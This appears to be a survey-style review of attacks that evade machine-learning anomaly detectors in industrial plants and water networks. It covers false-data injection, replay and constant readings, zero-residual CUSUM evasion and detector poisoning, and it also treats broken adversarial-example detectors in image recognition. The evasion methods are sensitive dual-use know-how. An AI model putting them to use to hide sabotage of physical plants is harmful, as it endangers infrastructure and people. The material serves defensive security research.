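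No regression on plant data would produce such a rule, so this proof does not settle whether the problem is hard for linear detectors. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is in slides for an October 2018 talk, and an earlier result supports them. In *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks*, Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012) study the linear consistency test for power grids. They look for the smallest number of meters an attacker must alter to change one chosen reading without affecting the residual. In a small example with five meters, the attacker could change one meter alone, but had to alter two or three to change any of the others. Finding this number is NP-hard in general, although they give a fast exact method for grids with meters on every line and node. Each consistency condition amounts to predicting one meter from others, so their problem is a special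 case of the regression problem in which all thresholds are zero. The regression problem must therefore be hard for linear models too.

In practice, a few dozen sensors are often manageable. For linear detectors, Ghafouri and colleagues rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which all conditions are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. They write $\tilde{y}_s = y_s + \delta_s$ and give each sensor a switch $\alpha_s$ that is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 if not. The limit on the number of sensors becomes

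$$-M\alpha_s \le \delta_s \le M\alpha_s, \qquad \sum_s \alpha_s \le B,$$

where $M$ is larger than any change the attacker could want. A switch at 0 forces the change to be zero, and a switch at 1 leaves it free. Each condition on a residual splits into two linear inequalities, one for readings that are too high and one for readings that are too low. Standard solvers then find the exact optimum by trying out the switches and discarding whole groups of combinations that cannot beat the best attack so far.

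The paper prints only the right-hand half, $\delta_s \le M\alpha_s$. Taken literally, that would let the attacker lower any reading without using any of the budget, so it is presumably an error. *Cyber Risk Analysis of Combined Data Attacks Against Power System State Estimation* (2017) uses the same kind of switches for attackers who falsify some grid measurements and block others.

With neural networks, the conditions on the residuals are no longer linear. Ghafouri and colleagues solve a series of local linear problems instead:

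1. Starting from the true readings, replace each network with its linear approximation at the current readings.
2. Solve the mixed-integer programme with the added condition that no reading moves by more than a small step.
3. Run the result through the real networks. If any residual exceeds its threshold, halve the step and solve again.
4. Otherwise, accept the new readings and repeat until there is no further gain or the iterations run out.

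For a detector that averages a neural and a linear prediction, the same method works with the average of the two sets of weights.

Every attack that this search accepts has passed the real detector, so the distortion it finds is achievable, but the search may miss a larger one. Suppose a nonlinear detector accepts readings from 9 to 11 and also from 4 to 5. A search that starts at 10 and lowers the reading in small steps will stop at 9 and miss the range from 4 to 5.

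Li, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, in *Adversarial Gaussian Process Regression in Sensor Networks*, use a similar local search against Gaussian process detectors. These detectors predict a standard deviation as well as an expected value, and allow larger residuals where the standard deviation is large. An attacker can therefore distort the critical reading further by moving the other sensors' readings into a region where the model is uncertain.

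### The Tennessee Eastman process

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the attacks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and makes two products from four reactants. Engineers have long used it to compare fault-detection methods. According to *Learning the Non-linearity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the process suits methods that learn from data because its equations are hard to derive.

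The plant has 41 measurements and 12 control inputs. Five of the sensors are critical because the plant's safety limits depend on them: the pressure, level and temperature of the reactor, and the levels in the stripper and the separator. To train the detectors, the researchers simulated 72 hours of normal operation from each of 20 starting states. Each run had 7,200 time steps with 53 values per step, for a total of about 7.6 million data points.

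The simulated attacker saw all measurements and control inputs, solved the optimisation problem and added the resulting errors to the readings. In the published run, the reactor pressure passed its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals about two hours after the attack began. At such pressures the reactor could explode. Ghafouri and colleagues do not state which detector was running or how many sensors the attacker altered, so the run cannot show how much a detector reduces this danger.

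Only the five critical sensors had detectors. Each detector predicted its sensor's reading from the current values of the 36 non-critical sensors and nine control inputs, so no critical sensor helped to predict another. The plant was therefore closer to the second row of the three-sensor table than to the rows with cross-checks.

With linear detectors, an attacker can alter at most six sensors in this arrangement and distort readings without changing any residual. The attacker alters one of the 36 sensors that the pressure model relies on, then shifts each of the five critical readings by exactly as much as its expected value has moved. Only the limits $\eta_s$ then restrict the distortion, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report which limits they used. Detectors on the other sensors would probably have restricted the attacker more, but the experiment did not include them.

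### Better predictions, weaker detectors

The researchers compared the linear, neural and averaged detectors on this plant. The neural networks, with two to four hidden layers of 10 to 20 neurons, predicted the critical sensors' readings more accurately than linear regression on both training and test data. Yet the neural and averaged detectors tended to allow larger undetected distortions than the linear one, often by a wide margin. The stripper level was the easiest reading to distort and the reactor temperature the hardest. Ghafouri and colleagues later used such differences between sensors to choose better thresholds.

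The programme for linear detectors finds the largest possible distortion, but the local search for neural detectors may find a smaller one. Where the neural detector did worse, the true gap is therefore at least as large as the measured one. For any sensor where the neural detector seemed more resistant, the search may have missed a distortion large enough to reverse the result.

A detector with better predictions can be easier to evade. The distortion an attacker can make without detection is the threshold plus the fall in the expected value caused by altering the detector's inputs. Better predictions leave smaller residuals on clean data, so the operator can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms. But they do not limit how far the attacker can lower the expected value.

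In the three-sensor example, suppose sensor 2 tracks sensor 1 a little better than sensor 3 does. A more accurate model might then give sensor 2 a weight of 0.9 and sensor 3 a weight of 0.1, and the operator might be able to lower the threshold from 1 to 0.6. If only sensor 1 has a detector and the attacker lowers sensor 2 by 4, the expected value of sensor 1 falls by 3.6. The attacker can then lower sensor 1's reading to 5.8 without triggering the detector, compared with 7 under the less accurate model.

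This can happen with any regression model, but a neural network gives the attacker more opportunities. A given change in the inputs shifts a linear model's prediction by the same amount whatever the other readings are, whereas a network may be much more sensitive at some combinations of readings than at others. Training on normal data also does little to determine how the network responds to combinations that never occur in normal operation, and an attacker is free to use those. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test these explanations and point only to the known vulnerability of neural networks to small, deliberate changes in their inputs.

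Accuracy and resistance can conflict even in linear models. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives a trade-off between the two that no algorithm can avoid, whatever its computing power or training data. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) shows that the conflict starts only beyond a certain level of accuracy, which depends on the strength of the attack. An operator who can accept a larger error on clean data therefore need not give up any resistance.

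A common explanation of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness fits the chemical plant less well. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describes a classifier that can use either one reliable feature or many weak ones. The weak features together give better accuracy, but an attacker who shifts all of them slightly can reverse the result. The attacker in the chemical plant can change only a few sensors, but by a lot, so relying on many inputs is an advantage. If the expected value is the average of 20 sensors, lowering one sensor by 4 lowers the average by only 0.2.

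The result also does not mean that simple models are always safer. Huang, Martin and colleagues attacked three regression models for astronomical data: a Bayesian neural network, a linear regression and a quadratic generative model. A generative model describes how the quantity of interest produces the measurements, while the other two predict the quantity directly from the measurements. Their results suggest that the generative approach is more robust.

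The averaged detector is disappointing, because earlier research had suggested that combining detectors improves resistance. This may be because averaging produces a single expected value, and the attacker only needs to stay close to that value. If altering the inputs lowers the linear prediction by 2 and the neural one by 3.6, the average falls by 2.8, which is more than with linear regression alone. An operator could instead run both detectors and respond to an alarm from either. The attacker would then have to evade both, and at the same thresholds could distort the reading no further than against the more resistant detector alone, but there would be more false alarms.

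### Evidence from other plants

Results from a single simulated plant may not generalise, and a study of real plant data reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) took 18 recorded attacks with false sensor readings from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and tried to modify each attack to evade it.

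In one of these attacks, a false high reading from a tank's level sensor makes the tank run too low. When the detector monitored only this sensor, the search found readings that stayed high and raised no alarm. After Kravchik and Shabtai added one more signal to the detector, the search still found undetected readings, but they would no longer have made the tank run low. Autoencoders gave the same result. For some other attacks, the search failed even against a detector monitoring one signal, and when they allowed only small changes, it failed every time. They suggest that physical laws, the continuity of signals and the control logic leave an attacker little room to distort readings.

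The effect of the added signal agrees with the three-sensor example, where a second check also shrinks the possible distortion. As Kravchik and Shabtai describe it, the search starts from a recorded attack and changes the readings until the residual is small enough. No term in the calculation rewards keeping the damage, so the search does not look for the most damaging undetected attack and can lose the damage even if a harmful undetected attack exists. They acknowledge that they tested only attacks already in the dataset and could not check the physical effect on the real plant.

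Zizzo and colleagues had more success on the same testbed. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), they attacked a detector that uses a recurrent neural network to predict readings from past values, and could hide real attacks by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

The detectors of Ghafouri and colleagues also compared current readings only with each other, not with past readings, so an abrupt fall in the reported pressure was no more suspicious than a slow one. A CUSUM test or a model of the plant's dynamics would probably have restricted the attacker further. However, the attack minimised the reading at each moment separately. An attacker who planned several hours ahead might do more physical damage under the same thresholds.

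Complete knowledge is the most generous assumption to make about an attacker. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) defends it as a way for operators to study the worst case, and for linear detectors, it lets them calculate a limit on the damage. It is also the usual assumption in this field. According to *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), the attacker had full access to the model's structure and parameters in most earlier evasion attacks on detectors that monitor several time series at once.

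## Does evasion still work when the attacker has limited access or knowledge?

Real attackers would rarely know as much as the one in the chemical-plant study. They may control only a few sensors, or know that a plant has a detector but not what kind, and they have to produce each false reading before the next one is due. Erba and colleagues tested all of these limits on water distribution systems and found that evasion usually still worked, though less well. Most later studies find that a weaker attacker can silence a detector, but their results differ on whether that attacker can still damage the plant while doing so.

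### Hiding an attack on a water network

The attacker in this study sits between the plant's local controllers and the central computer that runs the detector. The controllers still receive the true readings, so the false ones don't affect the process. The attacker does the damage by other means, such as opening a valve, and uses the false readings only to hide it. This makes evasion easier, because the false readings only have to look normal to the detector.

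Erba and colleagues used two datasets. For BATADAL, the simulated network with 43 sensors, they simulated the attacks again because the published data already contained some concealment. The second, WADI, comes from a real testbed in Singapore with reservoirs and consumer tanks. It records 82 sensors every second over 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. On WADI, the autoencoder detector, averaging its error over 60 seconds, had a recall of 0.68 and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

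They compared three ways of hiding an attack:

- **Replay.** The attacker sends the readings from the same hour a few days earlier. This takes no computation and no knowledge of the detector.
- **White-box search.** The attacker has a copy of the detector and knows its threshold. At each time step, the search finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the average error most. It repeats this until the average falls below the threshold or the search runs out of steps.
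- **Black-box network.** The attacker records normal traffic and trains an autoencoder on it. During the attack, this network receives the true readings and outputs a version closer to the normal patterns it has learned. A final step rounds the states of pumps and valves to permitted values and corrects related readings, so that a pump that is off also has a speed of zero.

When the attacker could change every sensor, replay did at least as well as the white-box search, because old readings are genuine and so agree with each other. This no longer held when access was limited. The table shows the detector's recall after each kind of concealment. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

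| Data | Sensors changed | Replay | White-box search | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL | 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| WADI | all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
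| WADI | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI | 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

When an attacker replayed old readings from 25 of the 43 BATADAL sensors, those readings contradicted the true ones from the other 18, and the detector caught far more of the attack than it would have without concealment. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the detector's recall unless the attacker controls at least 95 per cent of the sensors.

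Their own results don't support such a general rule. On WADI, replaying 70 of 82 sensors (85 per cent) still lowered recall, and so did replaying ten or fewer. On BATADAL, replaying only the sensors of one local controller cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. The number of replayed sensors probably matters less than how closely they are related to the sensors the attacker leaves alone.

### How limited was the attacker?

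The white-box search brought recall on WADI down to 0.12 by changing four sensors, but the attacker had to be able to read all 82 and change the four best-placed ones. Erba and colleagues chose these four separately for each physical attack, by first running the search without limits and noting which sensors it changed most often. A real intruder is unlikely to control exactly those four.

In a more realistic case, an intruder has broken into one local controller and can change readings only from the sensors connected to it. Under this limit, the white-box search cut recall to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.12 on WADI. The black-box network cut it to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.36 on WADI.

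Those attackers could still read the whole plant's data. In the most restricted test, the black-box attacker could read and change only the one controller's data, and recall fell to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. An attacker who knew almost nothing about the detector and saw only part of the plant could therefore still hide about a third of the time steps the detector would otherwise have caught.

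The black-box attacker doesn't need much recorded data either. When the attacker controlled all sensors and trained the network on 5 per cent of the normal BATADAL data, the detector's recall fell to 0.22 on average, compared with 0.14 when the network was trained on all the data. For WADI, 5 per cent is 16 hours of recording, and the paper gives conflicting figures for the resulting recall, 0.24 and 0.50.

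Recall here is the share of attack time steps that the detector flags, but an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. A recall of 0.12 is still well above the false alarm rate of 1 per cent, so a long attack could easily set off the alarm at some point. Erba and colleagues do not report how many of the 15 WADI attacks raised no alarm, so their results show that the detector became much weaker but not how often the attacker would stay hidden.

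### Other detectors and a live trial

The black-box network learns how the plant behaves and uses no information from the detector, so the attacker can try the same false readings on any detector. Erba and colleagues tested them on two other detectors, again with the BATADAL data. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for a detector based on a recurrent network, and from 0.67 to 0.18 for one based on a convolutional network. With only ten sensors changed, recall fell to 0.29 and 0.38 respectively.

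To use the learn-and-attack method against a load forecaster, the attacker needed a substitute model that reacted like the real one. Concealing an attack from an anomaly detector requires less knowledge of the target, because every detector trained on a plant's normal data has to accept readings that look normal for that plant. Replacing one such detector with another is therefore unlikely to make concealment much harder.

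Speed was not a serious obstacle. The black-box network took 2 to 5 milliseconds per time step. The white-box search took 0.6 seconds on average on WADI, where new readings arrive every second. But its times had a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds, so some of its false readings would probably have come too late.

Erba and colleagues then tried the attacks on the running WADI testbed. They trained a detector on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 sensors read every 10 seconds and the error averaged over five minutes. In seven hours without any manipulation, the detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then manipulated pumps and valves in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when nobody concealed them, and none when the attacker concealed them with either the white-box search or the black-box network.

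This trial shows that the calculations can run fast enough for a real plant, but the attacker could change every sensor's readings, so it doesn't show whether limited access would be enough there. The researchers also simulated these changes instead of intercepting the readings on the network.

### False readings prepared in advance

An attacker may not need machine learning to evade a detector. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four published detectors that learn from recorded data and use no physical model of the plant. The attacker records some normal data and prepares the false readings beforehand, without knowing the detector or its threshold. As in the earlier study, the false readings go only to the detector.

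Besides replay, two very crude methods were tried. One reports each sensor's long-run average as a constant value, and the other reports random noise with the sensor's usual mean and standard deviation. The table gives each detector's recall when the attacker could change every sensor that detector used.

| Detector | No concealment | Replay | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one sensor's recent pattern with its normal patterns | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
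| Checks rules found by data mining | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Autoregressive model with CUSUM | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Classifies several sensors at two points in time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The constant readings would look wrong to any human operator, since every display in the control room would freeze. Yet they defeated three of the four detectors. An autoregressive model that repeatedly receives the same value predicts roughly that value, so the residual is close to zero and the CUSUM statistic doesn't rise. Many of the mined rules apply only when something happens in the plant, such as a pump switching on, so they don't apply when the readings stay constant.

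Noise with the usual standard deviation failed to evade the autoregressive model because the readings changed too much from one step to the next. When the attacker reduced the standard deviation to 80 per cent of that value, the model's recall fell to 0.05.

Limiting the attacker's access did little to protect the mined rules. Changing 4 of the 43 BATADAL sensors, by replay or with constant values, cut recall from 0.47 to 0.01. Replay had raised the autoencoder's recall in the same network, so the effect of partial replay depends on whether the detector actually checks the relations between sensors. The mined rules were supposed to do this but missed the contradictions.

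The fourth detector resisted every attack except replay. It is a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes of data, and it takes readings from three sensors at two times, 100 time steps apart. Replaying two of the three sensors reduced its recall only to 0.77. To find out why it was so robust, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it without some of its inputs. When it used one sensor at two times, all their methods reduced recall to zero. When it used all three sensors at one time, holding each sensor at its median was enough. A version trained only on normal data was as robust as the original, so the robustness did not come from training on attacks.

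A detector apparently needs to compare sensors with each other and over time, but the evidence is only one detector with three sensors in a simulated plant. The failures of the other detectors also call for some caution. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors, and could not reproduce the published results of the rule-based one on SWaT or WADI. Their autoregressive detector used a single pressure sensor, although Urbina and colleagues, who had proposed it, had already found that models using more of the plant's data did better. A simple check for frozen sensors would presumably also detect the constant readings.

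### Evading a threshold the attacker does not know

An attacker who wants to stay just below the threshold of a CUSUM test, as in the attacks by Urbina and colleagues, has to know the threshold and continuously estimate the current value of the sum. Unpredictable sensor noise makes this estimate drift from the true value. The attacks in *Zero Residual Attacks on Industrial Control Systems and Stateful Countermeasures* (Ghaeini, Tippenhauer and Zhou, 2019) avoid the problem by never letting the sum grow.

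In a CUSUM test, residuals no larger than the bias $b$ never add to the sum. If the attacker reports

$$\tilde{y}_k = \hat{y}_k \pm b,$$

the residual is exactly $b$ and the sum stays at zero. The value of the threshold $\tau$ then doesn't matter. Despite the attack's name, the residual itself is not zero.

Such small errors can still do damage because they add up. For a water tank, the detector predicts the next level from the last reported one and the measured flows:

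$$\hat{h}_{k+1} = \tilde{h}_k + \frac{Q_{\text{in}} - Q_{\text{out}}}{A},$$

where $A$ is the area of the tank and the flows are volumes per time step. Each false level becomes the starting point for the next prediction. If the attacker subtracts an extra half a millimetre every second, the reported level is 30 centimetres too low after ten minutes, and the controller may still be filling a tank that is already full.

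This version of the attack requires the attacker to know $b$. In another version, the attacker sets the false residual to a fixed fraction of the residual that the true reading would have caused (Ghaeini and colleagues used 0.7). Since operators choose $b$ to be larger than normal residuals, an attacker who stays below the normal residual will usually stay below $b$. The false data also keep the shape of the plant's ordinary noise, which helps the attacker evade detectors that look for unusual noise.

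The attacker still needs to know a lot. They need the detector's model of the tank to calculate the level it predicts, and a separate estimate of the true level to know how close the tank is to overflowing. The published procedure also checks that the residual does not exceed $b$. The only thing the attacker does not need is the alarm threshold.

Ghaeini and colleagues used the attack to try to overflow a tank in SWaT, and report that it could force the process into an unsafe state without raising an alarm. The measurements they publish cover only a short period in which the level stays near half a metre. They also built a countermeasure, a classifier that uses sums of the readings and residuals over two minutes. Its precision and recall were above 99 per cent, but they had trained it on labelled examples of the same attack, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would detect a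 modified one.

### Evading a rule checker as well

Many plants already have simpler safeguards, such as rule checkers. One rule in SWaT requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the water in the first tank is at or below 500 millimetres. An attacker who fools a neural network may still break such a rule. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore attacks a detector and a rule checker together.

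The detector was a recurrent network that predicted the next reading of each sensor from the previous 12 seconds and passed its errors to CUSUM tests. The attacker knew this network completely but could learn only whether a given set of data passed the rule checker, which had 23 rules. The attacker sat between the sensors and the controllers and could alter all 51 signals used in the SWaT tests.

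The attack shifts each signal slightly, in a direction calculated from the network's gradients. The shift reduces the prediction error to hide an ongoing attack on the plant, or increases it to cause false alarms when the plant is running normally. If the resulting data break a rule, a genetic algorithm then looks for other pump and valve states, leaving the sensor values unchanged. It starts with a set of candidates, keeps those that pass the rules with the smallest changes, and combines and mutates them to get new ones.

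| Changes to the SWaT data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| 1% noise on sensors | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.4% |
| 10% noise on sensors | 0.65 | 0.58 | 48.8% |
| 10% noise on sensors, changed pump and valve states | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.8% |
| The same, adjusted to pass the rules | 0.14 | 0.76 | 39.6% |

Before the adjustment, the rule checker caught 88 per cent of the altered data, which brought accuracy back to 86.1 per cent. One rule about two pumps made 71 per cent of these catches, and seven rules caught nothing. After the adjustment, the data passed the rules and accuracy was 39.6 per cent. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can deceive both defences at once.

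The low accuracy comes mostly from false alarms. With the data adjusted to pass the rules, the detector still flagged 76 per cent of the attacked time steps, compared with 86 per cent before. Precision was 0.14, so about six of every seven flagged time steps were false alarms. This makes the method a poor way to hide an attack, though an attacker could use the false alarms to wear out the operators or to make an automatic recovery system replace good readings with estimates.

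The weakest manipulation in the table, 1 per cent noise on the sensors with no changes to pumps or valves, hid attacks much better: recall fell to 0.53. Jia and colleagues observe that the rules depend mainly on pump and valve states and that small changes to sensors don't affect them, so this manipulation might have passed the rule checker without adjustment, but they don't report testing this. They also relabelled the data after each manipulation, according to whether the altered sensor values left their permitted ranges, so some of the changes in the scores may come from changed labels.

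The genetic algorithm has to try many candidates, and on a running plant each failure could set off the alarm. The attacker would so presumably need a copy of the rule checker, which is more than the threat model suggests. Jia and colleagues worked with recorded data and did not test whether the false readings would damage a plant that received them.

### Can an attacker stay hidden and still do damage?

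The strongest contrary evidence comes from Kravchik and Shabtai, whose attacker could still evade a detector with one added signal but could no longer make a SWaT tank run low. This attacker had a harder task than the one in the WADI tests because the same false reading goes to the controller and the detector, so it must mislead the controller while looking normal to the detector. In the original attack, a level sensor reports a constant 700 millimetres for 20 minutes while a pump empties the tank. If the attacker changes the reading to look normal to the detector, the controller may detect that the tank is running low and stop the pump. The detector also uses past readings, so a false value has to fit the values before it, and the attacker must start changing the data earlier.

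Kravchik and Shabtai argue that an attacker at the sensors is a more practical threat than one at the controllers. Sensors are often spread over a large area, where an intruder can replace or recalibrate them, while the controllers are in a guarded building. But an attacker at the sensor cannot send one reading to the controller and another to the detector.

Erba and Tippenhauer replied in a single sentence that Kravchik and Shabtai had weakened the attacker from the earlier concealment study to demonstrate robustness. This is fair regarding access, since the attacker could no longer give the controller and the detector different data, but not regarding knowledge, because Kravchik and Shabtai gave their attacker the whole model, including its weights. Erba and Tippenhauer did not repeat the experiment with a stronger attacker.

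The table shows what each experiment allowed.

| Experiment | Where the false readings go | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment on BATADAL and WADI | Detector only | The whole detector, or only its general type | From two sensors to all | Recall |
| Readings prepared in advance | Detector only | Recorded normal data | From one sensor to all | Recall |
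| Zero-residual attack on SWaT | Controller and detector | The detector's model but not its threshold | The reported tank level | Alarms and the state of the tank |
| Attack on detector and rule checker | Controller and detector | The whole detector, and whether data pass the rules | All signals | Precision, recall and accuracy |
| Modified SWaT recordings | Controller and detector | The whole detector | Several sensors | Whether undetected readings exist and would keep their effect |

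The dispute hardly matters for attackers who can send false data only to the detector. They do the damage through pumps and valves, so their choice of false readings cannot undo it. Kravchik and Shabtai's finding applies to attackers who must use the false readings themselves to cause the damage.

Even those attackers can sometimes evade the detector and still do damage. The zero-residual attack used one false tank level to do both, and Urbina and colleagues pushed the acidity of the water past its safe limit in much the same way. Jia and colleagues also cite work by Feng and colleagues, who used generative networks to produce false sensor readings that evaded a recurrent detector while still achieving the aim of the attack. But the tank and acidity attacks faced fairly simple models of a small part of the plant. Kravchik and Shabtai may well be right that a detector with more signals leaves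 less room for damage, but their search did not try to preserve the damage, so it could not show how much room remains.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run a detector with many signals on a working testbed and place the attacker between the sensors and the controllers. The attacker would have to optimise over the whole attack, rather than one time step at a time, to maximise the physical effect, such as the fall in a tank's level, while keeping the detection statistic below the threshold. An independent gauge could measure the true level. If the best attack with a given number of sensors failed to empty the tank, that would be good evidence for Kravchik and Shabtai's position, at least for that plant. The live WADI trial had a running plant and a learned detector, but its false readings never reached the controllers.

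### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

An attacker who cannot evade a detector may be able to change what it classifies as normal if the operator regularly retrains it on live data. The attacker feeds it false readings during training, which is called poisoning, and carries out the real attack later.

Operators have good reason to retrain because real plants change. Kravchik and Shabtai found that many signals in SWaT had quite different distributions in the training data and the later test period, although the attacks in the test data may explain some of the difference. They warn that such signals would cause many false alarms, and recommend checking them periodically and retraining the model after significant changes. In the simulated BATADAL data, all but one of the 43 signals were stable, so tests on simulated data can easily miss the need for retraining.

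The temperature example shows how poisoning works. The detector compares the Zurich forecast with the average of Basel and Lucerne minus 0.5 °C, and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 3 °C. If the operator recalculates the 0.5 °C offset every week from the latest week's data, an attacker who controls the Zurich forecast can shift it in steps.

| Week | Added to the Zurich forecast | Constant in use | Typical residual | Constant after retraining |
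|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 °C | −0.5 | 2 °C | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 °C | 1.5 | 2 °C | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 °C | 3.5 | 2 °C | 5.5 |

No alarm goes off as long as ordinary errors stay below 1 °C. After three weeks, the detector's expected forecast is 6 °C too warm, which is twice the threshold. A forecast with that error now has a typical residual of zero, and the true forecast would set off the alarm.

Training on a longer period slows this down. If the operator uses the latest ten weeks, the first week of false data moves the constant by only 0.2 °C. But the operator retrains the detector so that it adapts to real changes in the plant, and a longer period slows that adaptation too.

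According to Jia and colleagues, Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoning on neural-network detectors by faking the signals of corrupted sensors during training or retraining, and certain attacks could then go undetected. The attacker needs lasting access, because the false signals have to continue through the training period. If the operator filters out data that triggered the alarm before using the rest for retraining, the attacker also has to keep every poisoned reading below the current threshold. Poisoning therefore still requires some evasion, but the attacker can do it in small steps while the plant is running normally.

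## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than predicting correctly on them?

The case for placing a detector beside a predictor rests on the assumption that detecting a manipulated input is easier than predicting correctly from it. Researchers in image recognition once hoped the same. They had found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Attempts to build networks that classify adversarial examples correctly mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead.

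### Ten detectors and their evasion

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors, mostly on two sets of small images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Their attacker looks for a slightly altered image $x'$ by solving

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big).$$

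The first term keeps the change small. The penalty $\ell$ falls as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong class, $\ell_2$ falls as the detector becomes less likely to flag the input, and $c$ sets the balance. An attacker who does not know about the detector leaves out $\ell_2$. The table shows how well five of the designs performed against both attackers. The last column gives the average size of the changes relative to those needed without the defence.

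| What the detector does | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always evaded, with changes 10% larger |
| Reads the classifier's inner layers with a second network | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, with changes 34% larger |
| Compares the last hidden layer with that of training images | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
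| Switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the output varies | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded in 98% of cases, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurs the image before classifying it | Undid 80% of the weaker attacks | Evaded, with changes no larger |

Even the fivefold changes on CIFAR-10 were invisible to people.

Another of the ten detectors used principal component analysis, which is also used in plant monitoring. It relied on adversarial digits having unusually large values in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced these values to the edges of the images. Edge pixels in MNIST are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks made them slightly brighter. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on them. The detector had detected a side effect of certain attacks, which an attacker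 could easily avoid.

The test of the randomised detector also shows how easily a weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner's first attack failed because gradient descent handled its penalty function badly, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images. With a better penalty function, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

### What counts as an adaptive test

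*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires an adaptive attack to come after the defence is complete, so any later change to the defence means a new attack is needed. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, five of which included a detector, and found stronger attacks on all thirteen.

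One of these detectors adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4 per cent of attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. Ordinary attacks are detectable because the classifier's confidence in the wrong class is either unusually low or unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by altering an image until its class scores matched those of a genuine image from another class. When they also averaged over the random noise, the detector flagged none of the attacks, though it flagged some clean images.

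Another defence gave each class its own detector and trained these detectors on attacked images. It proved weaker than Tramèr and colleagues first expected, because its designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool the detectors of all the wrong classes at once, when fooling one is enough. A corrected attack cut the share of images the defence handled correctly from 30 to 11 per cent, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. A second version still handled 37 per cent correctly, down from 55.

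The case closest to sensor data is a speech-recognition detector that transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues evaded it every time. Their median attack changed the sound wave by at most 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 units without the detector. The designers' own adaptive attack had sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change. They should have recognised this as a sign of an error in their attack, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole recording.

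Tramèr and colleagues recommend simple attacks that target the weakest part of the defence. The quantity the attack maximises should rise only when the attack gets closer to success, and the search should run from several starting points until it stops improving. Repeating an attack that broke an earlier defence is not enough, and they don't think any automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand. Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to report the detection rate together with the false alarm rate, and to test on more than one dataset.

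By this standard, the braking-system detector is untested, because the attacker did not take the detector into account. The search that Kravchik and Shabtai ran against water-plant detectors also fails to meet the standard, because its objective did not reward damage.

### How a detector becomes a classifier

Detectors have repeatedly been broken, but that might just mean that nobody has found the right design. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt that detecting adversarial inputs is easier than predicting correctly on them.

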